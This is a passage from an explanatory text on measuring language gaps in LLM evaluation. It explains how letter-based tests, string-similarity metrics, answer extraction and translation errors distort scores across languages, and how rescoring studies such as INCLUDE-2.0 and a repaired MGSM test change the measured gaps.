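If writing were the only problem, the language gap would disappear on letter tests. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tests this with more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams. The model may reason before it answers, but only its final letter is scored. Each question also has an English translation, so we can compare a model's scores on the same question in two languages.

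The researchers sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they require. Region-agnostic questions, such as those in physics, have the same answer everywhere. Region-embedded questions cover topics described mostly in local sources, such as traditional instruments. The table shows some of the average accuracies, in percent.

| Model | Region-agnostic, original language | Region-agnostic, English | Region-embedded, original language | Region-embedded, English |
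|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

All 19 open models did worse on region-agnostic questions in the original language than in English. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 16 points, even though it only had to give a letter and the questions required no local knowledge. The most likely explanation is that it often misread the question or the options.

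The best commercial models did better in the original language, even on region-agnostic questions. They may recall facts more easily in the language people usually write about them in, but that can't fully explain the physics results. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English, and nobody checked all of its translations. The largest subject in the test is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions, and a question about spelling or grammar may make little sense in English. As with MedAraBench, errors in the English versions could hide part of a gap.

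Romanou and colleagues also tried to identify facts that models lack. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if the 23 models as a group score at or below chance on it in both languages. Of the questions about region-specific facts, 13.6% were knowledge-dark. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. But the best models may still answer a knowledge-dark question correctly. If all four commercial models got it right and the other 19 got it wrong, the group would score 17%, below the chance level of 25%.

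When models could produce a fact in English but not in the original language, the main cause seems to be general difficulty with the language. Romanou and colleagues measured how much each model's score on regional questions dropped from English to the original language, then subtracted the drop on region-agnostic questions. The difference was never more than 5.8 percentage points.

Skorobogat and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they classified a model's mistakes on the original INCLUDE by hand. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of the mistakes were factual errors rather than misunderstandings. But their model was much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, and Bengali and Chinese have far more text than Ewe or Oromo. As models improve, misreading probably declines first in the languages with the most text, leaving missing facts as the main cause of errors there.

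### Should a failure to write count?

Researchers disagree about whether a test of a model in another language should include writing. Da Silva and Eicher had every model answer in English because answers in the target language would have tested writing as well as comprehension. Skorobogat and colleagues object to letter tests because people who use a model in their own language need it to write that language well. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their letter scores do not fully measure a model's ability to write.

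Much of this disagreement is about what the score is for. Failures to write the answer should count if the score is meant to show how useful a model is to a nurse who reads only Yoruba, but not if a researcher wants to know what the model has learned.

The distinction also matters to developers because the remedies differ. If the model lacks a fact, it needs more training data or a search tool. If it misreads questions, translating them into English may be enough. Kang and colleagues translated only the easy math problems that a detector had flagged as misunderstood, about a fifth of the set, and raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0%. If the model finds answers but can't write them in the target language, it could answer in English and a separate system could translate the answer, provided a good one exists for that language.

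"Stored knowledge" is harder to define than "usable answer", however. Lu and colleagues could recover some answers only by altering the model's internal numbers, which ordinary users cannot do. Whether the model knew those answers depends on which methods we allow for recovering them. A claim about what a model knows should therefore specify how the researchers elicited its answers, whether through option letters, answers in English, repeated attempts or changes inside the model.

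An evaluator can serve both purposes by marking each free-form answer twice, once for whether it is correct in any language and once for whether it is correct in the language the user asked for. If a model scored 60% on the first measure and 45% on the second, the 45% would be the score that matters to a Yoruba speaker. The developer could tell from the 15-point difference how often the model gave a correct answer in the wrong language. That difference would not include cases in which the model found the answer but wrote the wrong word.

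## How do string-similarity scores work, and where do they go wrong?

Surface-match metrics are the easiest way to mark free-form answers, because a short program can apply them and gives the same result every time. But the same answer can be spelled in many more ways in some languages than in others. Rejecting a good answer because of its spelling lowers m in the score model above.

### Seven ways to compare two texts

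Most programs clean up both texts first. The usual rules, which come from an English reading test called SQuAD, are to convert everything to lowercase, remove punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and reduce repeated spaces to one. Many recent papers, including *BOS Summary* (2026), still apply them.

Exact match gives 1 if the cleaned texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Containment gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere inside the reply.

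Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision, P, is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the reply. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

ROUGE-L usually combines precision and recall in the same way, but counts only shared words that come in the same order. "Man bites dog" has a word-overlap F1 of 1 against "dog bites man" but a ROUGE-L of 0.33, because the longest sequence they share is one word long.

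The other scores work on characters. Edit-distance similarity is

1 − d/L,

where d is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text.

Matching-block similarity, the sequence similarity that Python's SequenceMatcher computes, is

2M/T,

where T is the length of both texts together and M is the number of characters in matching blocks. The program finds the longest stretch that occurs in both texts, then searches again to the left and right of it. In an example from *MATA* (2026), "john , andy" and "john and andy" share two blocks of five characters, counting spaces, so the score is 2 × 10/24 = 0.83. The result can depend on which text comes first. "Tide" compared with "diet" scores 0.25, and "diet" compared with "tide" scores 0.50. The function that *MATA* uses also switches to SequenceMatcher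 only when another library is missing, so the same code may run different algorithms on two computers.

Finally, chrF counts the runs of one to six characters that the two texts share. It averages precision and recall over the six lengths, skipping any length that is too long for one of the texts, and gives recall more weight:

chrF = 5PR/(4P + R).

String-similarity scores can rate a wrong answer higher than a right one. For example, the reference might be "hypothyroidism" (an underactive thyroid) when the model wrongly answers "hyperthyroidism" (an overactive one). Turning one word into the other takes two edits and the longer word has 15 letters, so the edit-distance similarity is 1 − 2/15 = 0.87. The matching blocks "hyp" and "thyroidism" contain 13 letters and the two words have 29 in total, so the matching-block score is 2 × 13/29 = 0.90. If the reference is "Paris" and the model correctly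 answers "The capital is Paris", the 15 extra characters lower the two scores to 1 − 15/20 = 0.25 and 2 × 5/25 = 0.40.

| Score | "hyperthyroidism" for "hypothyroidism" (wrong) | "The capital is Paris" for "Paris" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Containment | 0 | 1 |
| Word-overlap F1, without "the" | 0 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L | 0 | 0.40 |
| Edit-distance similarity | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Matching-block similarity | 0.90 | 0.40 |
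| chrF | 0.71 | 0.54 |

All three character-based scores are higher for the wrong answer, "hyperthyroidism", than for the right one, "The capital is Paris". Any threshold low enough to accept the right answer therefore also accepts the wrong one.

The word-based scores and containment separate these two answers, but they fail on others. If the reference is "Paris", containment accepts "Lyon, not Paris". Containment is especially risky with short references, because they can appear inside unrelated words. The Swahili for "liver" is "ini", which is also the end of "mwilini" ("in the body"). A program searching for "ini" would accept "Moyo ndio unaosukuma damu mwilini", a sentence about the heart. English has the same problem with "liver" and "deliver". Matching only whole words avoids this, but causes trouble in languages that attach endings to words.

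### Where should the threshold be?

Evaluators must choose a threshold to turn a graded score into a yes-or-no mark, and their choices vary widely. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (2026) compares design options written by a program with those in real software records. It accepts a pair if its matching-block similarity reaches 0.6 or if one text contains the other. In one of its tests, no pair passed on any of the ten records. In the record it examines in detail, the most similar pair reached only 0.273. The paper treats the resulting zeros as a property of the metric and the data, not as evidence that the program failed.

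Koc (2025), in *Tiny QA Benchmark++*, tried to set the threshold from data. The benchmark is a set of very small question-and-answer tests in several languages, meant to catch sudden failures when developers change a system. Koc scored the models' answers by edit-distance similarity, then compared the answers accepted at each threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, with those that passed exact match. Agreement peaked at 0.95, where it was perfect. He suggests that thresholds from 0.85 to 0.95 may be reasonable in practice.

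This calibration shows how to imitate exact match, not how to find the answers a person would accept. Exact match rejects "The capital is Paris", so a threshold that also rejects it counts as a success. Arithmetic also nearly guarantees the perfect agreement at 0.95, because most of the answers in the benchmark are single words, numbers or short phrases. A single wrong character in a text of 19 characters lowers the similarity to 0.947, so two cleaned texts shorter than 20 characters can reach 0.95 only if they are identical.

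A threshold of 0.85, the low end of Koc's range, would accept "hyperthyroidism". His summary tables use an even lower threshold, 0.75, which he chose before the calibration. An early check with five human ratings per question provides some support for 0.75, but he gives few details about it.

A correct reply can fail because of its length alone. If a reply of *a* characters contains the reference answer of *r* characters, its edit-distance similarity is *r*/*a*. With "Paris" as the reference and a threshold of 0.75, any reply longer than six characters fails, and "Paris, France" scores 0.38. A model that answers in full sentences in Hindi and in single words in English would therefore score lower in Hindi even if its answers were equally correct.

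### Choosing the most similar option instead

An evaluator can avoid the threshold by comparing the reply with every answer option and counting it as the one it most resembles. Suppose the options are Paris, London, Rome and Berlin. "The capital is Paris" has an edit-distance similarity of 0.25 to "Paris" and 0.15 to "Berlin", the next closest, so the program correctly marks it right. If "hyperthyroidism" is among the options for the thyroid question, the reply "hyperthyroidism" matches that option exactly, so the program correctly marks it wrong.

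Aguirre, Caso and colleagues (2025) make the general case for this approach in *A-VERT*, arguing that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that a reply can differ from the reference by one negation and still score high. Their method compares the reply with every answer in a group of right answers and a group of wrong ones, then assigns it to the group containing the highest-scoring answer. They use small language models to measure similarity of meaning, but the decision rule would work with any of the seven scores above.

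Aguirre and colleagues tested the method on three English benchmarks with answers from three models, using human verdicts as the standard. The best version had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. It accepted 98.7% of the right answers, which implies that it also accepted about 7.5% of the wrong ones. It was therefore more lenient than strict, although Aguirre and colleagues say it favors neither group.

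Nearest-option marking also brings back much of what makes multiple choice easy. Even a meaningless reply is matched to one of the options, so it can be marked correct by chance. By edit distance, "I don't know" is closer to "London" than to the other three cities, with a similarity of 0.25, the same score as "The capital is Paris" got against "Paris". If London were the right answer, the model would be marked correct for saying it doesn't know. A vague or slightly wrong reply also gets credit if the other options are further off. A model that dates an event to 1430 instead of 1427 would pass if the distractors were in other centuries. This kind of matching recovered about half of the lost points in Piercy and colleagues' video tests.

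The evaluator also needs wrong answers, which a free-form test often lacks. One of the three benchmarks, bAbI, asks questions about short stories and stores only the right answer. Aguirre and colleagues had to collect the names and objects that its question-writing program could have used and treat them as the group of wrong answers. For a translated test, someone would have to do this in every language, and a poor set of wrong answers in one language would make the test easier in that language.

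A threshold accepts only answers that are close to the reference, while a nearest-option rule accepts any answer that is closer to the reference than to the alternatives. An evaluator could combine them by requiring the nearest option to reach a minimum similarity, but would then have to choose a threshold again.

### Why the errors differ between languages

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, point out that exact match and ROUGE were developed largely around English. English suits them because it has few word endings, puts spaces between words and uses separate words for "the" and "in". Many other languages attach their equivalents to the noun. In the table below, the reply in the other language is as good as the English one, but its word-overlap score is zero.

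| Reference and reply in English | Word F1 | The same pair in another language | Word F1 | Edit-distance similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| museum; the museum | 1.00 | Hebrew: מוזיאון; המוזיאון | 0 | 0.88 |
| Thessaloniki; in Thessaloniki | 0.67 | Turkish: Selanik; Selanik'te | 0 | 0.78 |
| Helsinki; in Helsinki | 0.67 | Finnish: Helsinki; Helsingissä | 0 | 0.64 |
| muscle; heart muscle | 0.67 | German: Muskel; Herzmuskel | 0 | 0.60 |
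| Paris; the capital is Paris | 0.50 | Chinese: 巴黎; 首都是巴黎 | 0 | 0.40 |

The museum example comes from *HeQ*, a Hebrew reading test (Cohen, Merhav and colleagues, 2025). English clean-up rules remove "the", so the English reply is an exact match. In Hebrew, "the" is a single letter at the start of the noun, and the same rules leave it in place. Containment would accept all five replies except the Finnish one, because the k in "Helsinki" becomes a g when the ending is added. Stems can also change in Czech, where "Praha" (Prague) becomes "v Praze" ("in Prague").

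Rich word endings don't always lower the score. If the reference is "heart", the correct reply "It is the heart that pumps blood in the body" has eight words after clean-up, one of which matches, so its F1 is 0.22. The Swahili version, "Moyo ndio unaosukuma damu mwilini", has five words and scores 0.33. Swahili scores higher because each word expresses more, which leaves fewer extra words to lower the precision.

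Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces treats the whole sentence "首都是巴黎" as one word and scores it 0 against "巴黎". If the program splits the text into characters instead, the sentence scores 0.57, slightly more than the 0.50 for the English sentence. But a wrong answer can also get credit for sharing characters with the right one. Beijing (北京) and Nanjing (南京) share their second character, so answering with the wrong city scores 0.50 in Chinese and 0 in English.

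Spelling varies too. Arabic newspapers write "Google" as غوغل or جوجل, depending on the country, and the two spellings share half their letters. Serbs write Belgrade as "Beograd" or "Београд", which to a computer have no characters in common, because even the letters that look alike have different codes.

String-similarity scores can reject correct numbers and give credit to wrong ones. "١٩٤٨" is 1948 in the digits common in much of the Arab world, but it scores 0 against "1948" on every metric unless the program converts the digits. "1921" has an edit-distance similarity of 0.50 to "1948", though a wrong year deserves no credit. Removing punctuation turns both "3.5" and the German "3,5" into "35", so a reply that is wrong by a factor of ten becomes an exact match.

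Some mismatches are invisible to a reader. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a numeric code, often allows two ways to store the same text. For example, a Korean syllable can be stored as one code or as a sequence of codes for its letters. "서울" (Seoul) takes two codes in one form and five in the other, with none in common, so two identical-looking answers can have a similarity of 0. Koc warns evaluators to convert both texts to the same form before comparing them.

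Lowercasing can itself create a mismatch. Turkish spells Istanbul with a dotted capital, "İstanbul", and Python's standard lowercasing function turns the "İ" into an "i" followed by a separate dot character, so the result no longer matches "istanbul". A clean-up rule that removes only the punctuation marks on an English keyboard also leaves the Chinese full stop in place, so "巴黎。" doesn't match "巴黎", even though "Paris." matches "Paris".

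ROUGE can fail for an entire script. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports that ROUGE's default program skips most Cyrillic characters, and that some correlations between ROUGE and other scores on Ukrainian answers were undefined.

### Can better clean-up rules fix this?

Many evaluators now adapt the rules to each language. Ousidhoum and colleagues reduce words to their basic forms in heavily inflected languages such as Arabic, and remove accents in Spanish, French and Greek. In *Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept Turkish answers with or without a case ending and have people review the results.

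These rules prevent many false rejections, but they can merge words that mean different things. Without accents, the Spanish "papá" (dad) becomes "papa" (potato), and the French "pêche" (peach, or fishing) and "péché" (sin) both become "peche". This rarely matters for a question about a capital city, but the risk differs by language, and English uses almost no accents.

Researchers disagree about whether adapting scoring rules to each language makes scores comparable between languages. *Better Decomposition, Free Aggregation* (2026) uses language-specific rules for splitting words, lowercasing and punctuation, and states that this makes exact match and F1 comparable across its nine languages, which include Thai, Swahili and Korean. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also adapts its rules, removing Spanish and Arabic articles and splitting Chinese and Japanese into characters. But it warns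 that F1 in Chinese and Japanese is not comparable with the other languages, because F1 is calculated from characters in those two languages and from words in the rest.

The warning is more convincing, because adapted rules can stop a program from failing outright in a language but don't make a Chinese character equivalent to an English word. Exact match avoids the problem of unequal units, but it can still mark a correct answer wrong if it is spelled differently from the reference. *XHotpotQA* (2026) gives every language its own clean-up and word-splitting rules, but stores only one reference answer per question. If a name has three common spellings in a language, a model that uses either of the two that aren't stored gets no credit. Storing several references and taking the best score, as *BOS Summary* and *On the Tip of the Tongue* do, helps only if every language has an equally thorough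 list.

### How well do the scores agree with people?

Researchers have known for years that word overlap misses correct answers. Aguirre and colleagues trace one line of work to Risch and colleagues, who in 2021 trained a language model to score how close two answers are in meaning because metrics based on shared words were too limited. That method compares a reply only with the right answer, so it can accept a reply that is similar but wrong.

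In their Hebrew paper from late 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested three string metrics on pairs of texts that people had judged. One set paired different correct answers to the same question, and these pairs should score high. The other paired 100 wrong answers with the reference answers, and these should score low. They also proposed a metric that combines word overlap and edit distance. For each word in the reference, their program finds the most similar word in the reply by edit distance, then adds up these similarities and divides by the number of words in the longer text.

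| Metric | Average for two correct answers | Average for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.576 | 0.019 |
| Edit-distance similarity | 0.389 | 0.233 |
| The mixture | 0.727 | 0.093 |

Edit distance barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The mixture scored correct answers much higher than F1 did, and wrong answers only slightly higher. The comparison on wrong answers favors F1, because the researchers picked wrong answers whose F1 was below 0.1. They also had to switch back to F1 for texts that were mostly digits, because different numbers, such as 1948 and 1921, can share digits.

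The mixture suits short extracts from a passage, which the Hebrew test requires. It does not help with our two English examples, where it gives "hyperthyroidism" 0.87 and "The capital is Paris" 0.25. Chat models tend to answer in full sentences, like the second example. On the Hebrew test, ChatGPT scored 9.4% by exact match and 37.9% by the mixture, while a much smaller model trained on the test's own examples scored 62.7% and 78.2%. Cohen and colleagues found that ChatGPT was often wrong, but also that its correct answers started or stopped in the wrong place.

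*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence from several languages. It contains questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, collected from native speakers, along with English translations. Two people judged each model's answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. The paper then measured how closely the automatic scores followed these judgments.

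String metrics ranked the models much as human judges did, with rank correlations of 0.87 for chrF and 0.83 for ROUGE-L. Libovický and colleagues attribute this agreement to the many names among the answers, which leave little room for paraphrase. But each ranking contained only five models of very different ability, which are easy to put in order. On individual answers, the correlations fell to 0.59 for chrF and 0.48 for ROUGE-L, so a metric that is good enough for choosing a model can still be unreliable for scoring single answers.

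*Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) compared metrics with human ratings of news summaries in eight languages. As expected, the agreement was weaker than for short answers, because summaries leave far more room for rewording. The table gives the metrics' correlation with human ratings of coherence.

| Languages | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Yoruba | 0.19 | 0.02 |
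| Japanese and Turkish | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Spanish and Ukrainian | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Arabic and Hebrew | −0.23 | −0.46 |

In Arabic and Hebrew, summaries with higher scores tended to get worse ratings from people. Splitting words into smaller pieces before applying ROUGE-L raised its correlation with those ratings from −0.23 to 0.08. Reducing words to their dictionary forms changed the correlation for BLEU, another word-overlap metric, from −0.30 to 0.30. But splitting words lowered the ROUGE-L correlation to 0.14 for Chinese and Yoruba and to 0.17 for Japanese and Turkish.

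The negative correlations may partly result from how Mondshine and colleagues combined the languages. They computed each correlation over both languages in a group. People rated the Hebrew summaries 3.8 for coherence on average and the Arabic ones 2.6. If a metric scored Hebrew lower than Arabic, the combined correlation could be negative even if the metric worked properly within each language. This can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier study they cite found negative correlations for ROUGE in Hebrew alone.

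### Why equal scores can hide unequal quality

A model's average score on a string metric mixes the scores of its right and wrong answers. If a share k of the answers is right, right answers score r on average and wrong answers score w, then

average score = k × r + (1 − k) × w.

Both r and w depend on the language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that right answers average 0.90 in English and 0.70 in language B, because B has more endings and spellings. Wrong answers average 0.20 in English and 0.30 in B, perhaps because words in B share more letters. A model that gets 60% right in both languages scores 0.62 in English and 0.54 in B, a gap of 0.08 despite equal accuracy. To reach 0.62 in B, the model would need to get 80% right.

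Using a threshold doesn't remove the problem, because r (now the share of right answers that pass) and w (the share of wrong answers that pass) can still differ between languages. Exact match keeps w close to zero, but r may be much lower in Turkish than in English. By exact match, models on Koc's tests averaged 86.1% in English, 60.0% in French, 36.3% in Turkish and 29.1% in Japanese. The questions differ between languages, and the clean-up rules he describes remove only English articles, so these figures don't show how much less the models knew in Japanese.

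The Slovak results in *CUS-QA* show that answers of equal quality can get unequal scores. People accepted 46.2% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers in Slovak and 45.8% of its answers to the same questions in English. Its chrF scores were 39.2 in Slovak and 32.5 in English, which would suggest the model is clearly better in Slovak.

chrF even scored Mistral 7B slightly higher in Slovak than in English (15.5 against 14.9), although people accepted only 12.8% of its Slovak answers and 20.9% of its English ones. Longer English answers may explain part of this. When the judges also required an answer to be true throughout and to contain only what the question asked for, the share they accepted fell by 9.1 points in English, to 11.8%, but by only 1.4 points in Slovak, to 11.4%. Many of Mistral's correct English answers evidently contained extra or false material, which lowers chrF's precision. The same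 explanation doesn't work for Llama, which lost about three points in each language under the stricter standard.

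## How much of a measured gap is made by the scoring?

Researchers can test this by marking a model's answers again under a different rule. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the language gap must come from the marking. Researchers have also fixed faults in a test and run it again, and one group trained models in two languages on the same content to see whether a test would still show a gap.

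### Finding the letter in a reply

A model's score can depend on how its letter answer is read, even though letter scoring seems to leave the least room for error. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) told six models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, then compared the option each model chose in its written reply with the letter that had the highest first-token probability. For Llama 2 7B, the two differed on 51.4% of the questions. Chat models often begin with a word such as "Sure", and the probabilities of the four letters at that position poorly predict the answer that follows. Llama 2 7B scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by its written replies. Mistral 7B followed the instruction more often, so the two answers differed on only 10.2% of the questions and its scores were almost the same, at 53.2% and 53.6%. Scoring written replies doesn't always help a model,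 though, because Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, where the first-token method still recorded a letter.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found a larger difference for Gemma 7B, which scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text. Gemma usually begins by repeating the word "Answer:", so its first token isn't a letter, and the letter that the first-token method records means very little.

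Identifying which option a reply chose can also introduce errors. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had four people record which option the model chose in each of 1,000 replies from eight models with at most 8 billion parameters. The table shows how well three automatic methods agreed with these people, measured by Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| How the evaluator finds the chosen option | Model replies freely | Model reasons first | Prompt fixes the answer format |
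|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.75 | – | 0.94 |
| Search for set phrases, such as "Answer: B" | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| xFinder-Llama, a model trained to extract answers | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Another person | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The methods give nearly the same score when the model keeps to a fixed format, but their scores differ more when it writes freely. This difference can change the conclusion of an experiment. When a newer Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its score on a corrected version of MMLU fell from 55.2% to 53.0% with the phrase search, but rose from 57.1% to 58.0% with a trained extractor.

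The extractor can also bias the score. Molfese and colleagues gave it replies that listed the options and stated that one was correct, without identifying it. The extractor should have reported no answer, but on MMLU questions it named an option 59% of the time. Of those options, 68% were right, so it was apparently solving the questions itself.

These three studies used only English questions. Such errors affect a measured language gap if they are more common in one language than in the other, or so common in both that little is left to compare.

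### Marking the same Bengali answers twice

*Script Fragmentation and Format* tested ten open models on eight English tests and on Bengali translations made by GPT-4o-mini. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the study does not compare option letters with free-form answers. The prompt told the model to reply with "Correct Answer:" followed by its choice. Under strict matching, a reply earned a mark only if, after some cleanup, it began with the expected answer. A GPT model then judged the same replies by meaning, regardless of form.

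The researchers also report a format-failure rate for each model and language, which is the share of replies that do not begin with one of the question's valid answers, right or wrong. The rate therefore counts a reply that explains its reasoning before giving the right option, but not one that opens with a wrong option.

On average, the models scored 18.0 points higher in English by strict matching and 16.9 points higher according to the judge. The two scoring methods differ more on the gaps for individual models. The table shows gaps in points, and its last two columns leave out HellaSwag, a test on which the judge made systematic errors.

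| Model | Format failures, English | Format failures, Bengali | Gap, strict | Gap, judge | Gap, strict, no HellaSwag | Gap, judge, no HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.9% | 24.7% | 29.5 | 8.9 | 24.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 19.0% | 28.1 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 14.0% | 21.2% | 23.6 | 14.1 | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 49.4% | 20.0% | −17.9 | 5.7 | −18.8 | 6.4 |
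| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 72.1% | 5.8 | 29.9 | 5.1 | 33.4 |
| Average of the other five | 2.1% | 3.2% | 22.2 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 21.3 |
| Average of all ten | 15.0% | 17.3% | 18.0 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 19.2 |

Qwen2.5 72B followed the format almost perfectly in English but broke it in a quarter of its Bengali replies. Strict matching counted those replies as wrong, which more than tripled the gap. The effect was large on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where Qwen broke the format in 58.2% of its Bengali replies. The gap there was 62.4 points under strict matching and 17.6 under the judge's scoring. This is the reversal described earlier, in which such failures in one language make a letter test exaggerate the gap.

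DeepSeek-R1 70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason in writing before it answers, had the opposite problem. It broke the format in half of its English replies but only a fifth of its Bengali ones. Strict matching gave it 45.8% in English and 63.8% in Bengali, which made it look better in Bengali. The judge gave it 93.5% in English and 87.9% in Bengali, the highest score of any model in each language.

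Strict matching shrank Mistral 7B's gap even though the model broke the format about equally often in both languages. It did so in nearly three quarters of its replies, which left it with 17.0% in English and 11.2% in Bengali, scores too low to allow a gap of 30 points. The judge gave it 62.7% and 32.8%. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, Mistral broke the format only about 2% of the time in each language, and the gap was nearly the same under both methods, at 12.5 points by strict matching and 12.2 according to the judge.

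We can check these explanations without relying on the judge. Dividing a model's strict score by the share of its replies in the right form gives its approximate accuracy on those replies. The gap then becomes 10.8 points for Qwen2.5 72B, 10.8 for DeepSeek-R1 70B and 23.5 for Mistral 7B, so all three gaps move closer to the judge's figures. The check is rough because it assumes that the model was right equally often in the excluded replies, and because it gives more weight to the tests on which the model followed the format.

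On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the judge's errors fell mainly on English. This lowered English scores and made the language gap look smaller than it was. Seven of the ten models scored between 58.3% and 90.5% in English by strict matching, but only between 35.2% and 42.3% according to the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge rejected bare option labels because they don't repeat the text of the continuation. The two DeepSeek models, which tend to restate the text, were not affected.

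Without HellaSwag, the judge's average gap rises above the strict one, at 19.2 points against 16.3, so including or excluding this one faulty test changes which method shows the larger average gap. Excluding it also makes the results for individual models easier to interpret. The two methods now agree to within two points for each of the five models with few format failures. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the five that often broke the format. Strict matching exaggerates the gap for three of them and hides or reverses it for the other two.

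This is strong evidence against assuming that multiple-choice tests always understate language gaps, but it doesn't establish how large the true gap is. Only one judge marked the replies, and nobody systematically checked its verdicts or the Bengali translations. Neither way of marking can explain some of the results. For example, the judge marked 12.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to grade-school math problems correct in English, but 47.7% in Bengali. The researchers suspect a remaining fault in how they ran the test.

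### Answers in another script

Format failures can come from the scoring program as well as the model. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (Swastik R, 2026) tested eight models on 980 science and math questions about images, in English and six Indian languages. For multiple-choice questions, the scoring program searched each reply for a Latin letter from A to D. It didn't recognize option letters in Indian scripts, the words for "yes" and "no", or the text of an option.

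For one model, Aya-Vision-8B, the program found no answer in 9.1% of the English replies, 21.9% of those in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi (Indo-Aryan languages), and 54.3% of those in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada (Dravidian languages). The model's accuracy was 13.2 points lower in the Dravidian group than in the Indo-Aryan group. Swastik R rescored the replies in two ways, once leaving out those with no answer found and once giving them the credit that a blind guess would earn. The difference between the two groups fell to between 4.1 and 6.2 points. The second method also reduced the model's gap between English and the Dravidian languages from 28 points to about 16.

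The real difference between the two groups could be smaller still, and it would disappear if about 40% of the unreadable replies contained the right answer. Someone would have to check those replies to find out.

Even with perfect extraction, the questions themselves would still be a problem. A machine translation system produced all the Indian-language versions, and a model-assisted check of 300 of them found a major error or omission in 19%. Native speakers have not yet confirmed this figure, but it suggests that some of the remaining gap comes from translation.

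### Repairing a math test

In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tried to correct both kinds of fault in MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school math problems that professionals translated into ten languages. The model writes out its solution, and a program looks for the final number and compares it with the stored answer.

In the first results, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili but only 80.0% in French, although far more training text exists in French than in Swahili. Ten other models also did poorly in French, which suggested a fault in the test.

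One cause was how numbers are written in French. The scoring program, which came from a widely used Kaggle page, deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point. It therefore read "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2, and "12,00", a price of twelve, as 1,200. In Bengali, some models wrote answers in Bengali digits, which didn't match the stored answers. Peter and colleagues wrote a program that handles these conventions.

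The other cause was mistranslation. A question about how many girls are not in the Girl Scouts became, in German, a question about how many are. In another problem, "round to the nearest dollar" became "round up". The researchers had Gemini retranslate the faulty questions and reworded 22 English questions that were wrong or unclear.

The table shows the gap between English and another language, in points, with each correction alone and with both.

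| Model and language | Original | New number reading only | New questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 10.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5, Japanese | 6.4 | 6.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 12.0 | 56.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 17.6 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 18.4 |

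For GPT-5 in French, the two corrections together reduced the gap to 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250. Gemma's large gap in Bengali arose mostly because the scoring program couldn't read the digits in its answers. Fixing that alone, without changing any questions, raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 86.4%. But GPT OSS 20B still scored 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English after both corrections, so this gap is probably mostly real.

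The new questions are weaker evidence than the new program. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong. They had Gemini retranslate each question, tested the models on it again, and repeated the process or reworded the original if the models still failed. If a question was hard in Japanese for a reason other than bad translation, this process could have rewritten it until the models could solve it, removing a real gap along with the false ones. The examples they publish are plainly errors, but the table doesn't show how many of the other changes corrected errors.

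The corrected test is also too easy for the best models, which score above 98% in most of the languages. Peter and colleagues warn that harder tests might still show large gaps.

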